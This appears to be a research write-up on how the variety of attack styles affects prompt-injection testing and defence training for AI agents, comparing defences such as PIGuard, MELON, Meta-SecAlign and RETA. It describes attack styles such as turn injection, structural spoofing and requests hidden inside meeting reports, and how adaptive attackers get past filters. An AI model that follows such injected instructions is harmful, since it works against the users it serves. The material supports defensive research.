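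A test can also miss weaknesses when attackers are free to use every style. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows that Gemini 3.8 Flash survived a general adaptive attacker in 60% of tool-use scenarios at 150 attempts. When the attacker could use only turn injection, a form of structural spoofing, the model survived in 36% of the same scenarios. The general attacker could presumably have used turn injection too, but it probably used too many of its attempts on other styles. The restricted attacker may also have had better instructions for its one style, which would explain part of the gap.

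Either way, a developer who relied on the general attacker would have overestimated the model's survival rate by at least 24 percentage points. The same could happen in an open competition where people can try any attack but mostly use ones they already know.

### Defences that look strong on fixed templates

A narrow test can also favour the wrong defence. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* compares several defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, in AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. The table gives the average share of scenarios in which attacks succeeded, for five fixed templates and six adaptive attackers. RETA is the researchers' own defence.

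| Defence | How it works | Fixed templates | Adaptive attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| Sandwiching | Puts reminders around retrieved text | 17.1% | 16.3% |
| PIGuard | Filters out text that looks like an injection | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| MELON | Compares the agent's actions with a hidden second run | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injections | 3.5% | 12.5% |
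| RETA | Trains the model to check each action against the user's task | 2.9% | 2.9% |

The templates ran on 420 scenarios and the adaptive attackers on only 40, which the researchers chose because the undefended model was vulnerable in them. Comparing defences within a column is therefore safer than comparing the two columns.

PIGuard reduced the success rate of fixed templates by 90% but gave no protection against adaptive attackers. Templates succeeded about five times as often against sandwiching as against PIGuard, but adaptive attackers succeeded only half as often against sandwiching. A developer choosing between the two on the template results would have picked PIGuard, which is the weaker defence against adaptive attackers.

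Filters are especially easy to misjudge in this way, because they learn what injections usually look like. The researchers illustrate the problem with an attack that places its request in a report on a meeting, with no direct order for a filter to recognise. But adaptive attackers also see the result of each attempt and try again, so variety in style explains only part of their success. Adapting doesn't always help. SecurityWeek reports that adaptive attacks raised the success rate against Gemini 2.0's defences in 16 of 24 cases.

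A lower success rate doesn't necessarily mean that fewer kinds of attack work. According to Damianakis and Psounis, He and colleagues tested three defences with ASPIRE and found that PIGuard lowered the success rate most but eliminated only 12.5% of the combinations of consequence, method and environment, while MELON eliminated 18.8%. None of the three reduced the number of attack methods that worked.

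### Training on clustered attacks

Developers also train models on successful attacks, so a narrow set could leave the next model vulnerable to attacks outside it. In the most direct test, a pilot experiment, the RETA researchers took a training set of fixed templates and added attacks from RL-Hammer, the automated attacker that tends to settle on one pattern. The added attacks clustered on two templates. After training on the combined set, Qwen3-4B became better at resisting attacks like those in the set, but an unseen family of attacks succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%.

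This result is weaker than it looks. The "before" figure seems to come from the model with no defensive training, since the other "before" figures match that model's. If so, the experiment doesn't show what the clustered attacks added to the effect of the original templates. The rise also comes from a single training run, and it amounts to 21 more successes if each family had 420 test cases, as the set-up suggests.

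The same training also helped elsewhere:

| Qwen3-4B | Attack success, five held-out families | Attack success, adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defensive training | 33.3% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
| Trained on the combined set | 19.6% | 40.0% | 49.5% |
| The same, with reasoning about the user's task | 4.2% | 27.5% | 54.6% |

The average for the five held-out families fell even though one of them rose, so the average for the other four must have dropped from about 35% to 17%. But two of those four are the templates the added attacks clustered on, so they were hardly unseen, and the averages don't show how much of the improvement came from them. The adaptive search also succeeded less often, in 16 of 40 scenarios instead of 23, which is better evidence that narrow training gave some general protection.

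The last row suggests that results depend on more than the choice of attacks. Held-out attacks succeeded much less often when the researchers also taught the model to check whether its next action followed from the user's request. A model that learns a general rule may need fewer examples of each style than one that learns to recognise suspicious text.

### Evidence for broader training sets

The RETA researchers also compared two versions of the automated attacker, one of which earned a reward for using unfamiliar strategies. They divided each run into phases, trained a fresh defender on the attacks from each phase, and tested it against ChatInject, a held-out family of attacks. ChatInject's success rate rose from 20% in the first phase to 25% in the last without the reward, but fell from 50% to 20% with it.

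The trends suggest that variety helps, but the final defenders differed by only five points. By the researchers' measure, the attacks in the two first phases were about equally familiar, yet the defenders trained on them differed by 30 points, so something other than variety must have had a large effect.

A later comparison shows a bigger difference. When the researchers trained the defender only on fixed templates, attacks from held-out families succeeded 26.0% of the time and an adaptive search succeeded 50.0% of the time. When they trained it on attacks from the varied red-teaming run, the rates were 4.2% and 17.5%. The researchers don't say whether the two training sets were the same size, and the generated attacks may have been stronger as well as more varied. Two of the published figures for the defender trained on varied attacks are identical to those for the reasoning version in the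 pilot, so there may be a copying error.

An experiment that holds the amount of data constant would be more informative. Damianakis and Psounis cite one on jailbreaks. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas and colleagues, 2026) found that, for training sets of the same size, covering more attack skills improved robustness to unseen attacks. They also cite HarmBench, where adversarial training gave the least protection against attacks unlike the one used in training. Both results concern chatbots producing harmful content. An agent has a harder task because it has to ignore the injection and still finish the user's work.

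Adversarial question-answering data often didn't help models on unfamiliar datasets either. But its writers had targeted a single model, so a lack of variety in their styles wasn't necessarily the cause.

According to Damianakis and Psounis, Google DeepMind trains Gemini on a broad variety of attacks because training on hand-written ones may not generalise. They also report that it rewards its automated attacker for new methods of manipulation but not for new wording. Anthropic found that training a model to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pasted. This problem concerned how the text reached the model rather than its style, so a training set can include every style of attack and still be too narrow.

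### Reasons to keep testing the same styles

The best-known counterexample is SecAlign, a 2025 defence that trains a model to prefer responses that carry out the user's task over responses that obey an injection. Its developers trained the model on only two simple types of attack and reported that it also resisted stronger, unseen ones.

Later tests of its successor, Meta-SecAlign, gave very different results. In the RETA tests, adaptive attackers succeeded 12.5% of the time on Qwen3-4B and 5.0% on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 32.1% and 14.2% without a defence. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues succeeded at least 95% of the time. Human attacks from LLMail-Inject succeeded 32% of the time.

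The attackers, budgets and scenarios differed too much for a direct comparison. This kind of training seems to give real protection, though a determined attacker can still overcome it. Nobody appears to have trained the same defence on more styles while keeping everything else the same, so we can't tell from these failures whether its narrow training set caused them.

Testers also have a statistical reason to repeat a style. If an attack style works in 1% of independent attempts, testers who try it 300 times have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. If they divide the 300 attempts equally among 30 styles, their chance of seeing that style succeed falls to about 10%. A test that tries many styles only a few times each can therefore miss a style that works.

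A repetitive set of attacks is most useful when real attackers also repeat themselves. Most injections found in the scan of 1.2 billion web addresses came from a fairly small set of templates. Suppose 90% of real attacks use one style and 10% another, and both succeed 30% of the time. A defence that cuts the common style's success rate to 5% and doesn't affect the other would reduce the overall rate to 7.5%. If the attackers then all switched to the other style, the rate would return to 30%. The value of a narrow defence therefore depends largely on how quickly attackers would switch.

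System-level defences depend less on knowing the attack styles, because they restrict which actions an agent can take or which data can influence them, whatever the injected text says. Damianakis and Psounis took attacks that AUTOPI had found against an undefended model and replayed them in 351 scenarios with three such defences. Only 2.6% to 8.3% worked again. The attacks hadn't been adapted to the defences, so a real attacker would probably do better. With the defences in place, the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed also fell by 18 to 32 percentage points.

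### Running a crowdsourced exercise

The simplest improvement for organisers of red-teaming exercises is to report which attack styles were covered alongside the success rate. Damianakis and Psounis recommend this for benchmarks, defences and automated attackers, along with separate results for each class of attack. Organisers should also publish the number of attempts in each style, including failures. AUTOPI and ASPIRE show that attackers can rank differently on coverage and success rate. No one appears to have tested whether reporting coverage leads organisers to collect better attacks or developers to build better defences.

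Organisers should count each group of near-duplicates once when they measure variety, but include every attempt in the success rate. They could separate each template from the request it contains, as Damianakis and Psounis did where possible, and then group the near-duplicate templates. They would need to publish the similarity threshold they used, since past studies have used values from 0.8 to 0.95.

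Near-duplicates can also inflate a trained defence's test score. Suppose 400 of 1,000 successful attacks are versions of one template, and a developer randomly puts 800 attacks in the training set and 200 in the test set. About 80 of the test attacks will be versions of that template, so a defence that had learned to block only that template would stop about 40% of the test attacks. Putting every version in the same set would avoid this, but there seems to be no published test of how much the correction would change the results of a crowdsourced exercise.

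Holding out whole styles is a stricter check, because the defence then faces attacks that differ in more than wording. The RETA researchers have tried a version of this with automated attacks, starting their attacker from six families of template and testing the defence on five others. However, the pilot's automated attacker ended up imitating two of those five, which shows how easily a held-out style can return. Organisers should therefore check the training texts themselves, not just the names of their sources.

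Holding out a style is harder with human attacks, which often combine several. In the competition on 13 models, 51% of attempts gave a plausible reason for the harmful action, so holding out that style would remove about half the data. In the PIAtlas scheme, nearly every text contains instruction manipulation, so organisers can't hold that class out. Less common styles are more practical, and organisers could hold out a different one each time and average the results. They could also hold out some participants, so that a model can't score well by learning the habits of a few prolific attackers.

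The most useful missing experiment would be to train the same model on two equally large sets of successful human attacks, one with a few common styles and the other with many, then test both versions against styles found in neither set and against adaptive attackers. Damianakis and Psounis propose a similar comparison for automated attacks. They have released AUTOPI's attacks but have not yet trained a defence on them.
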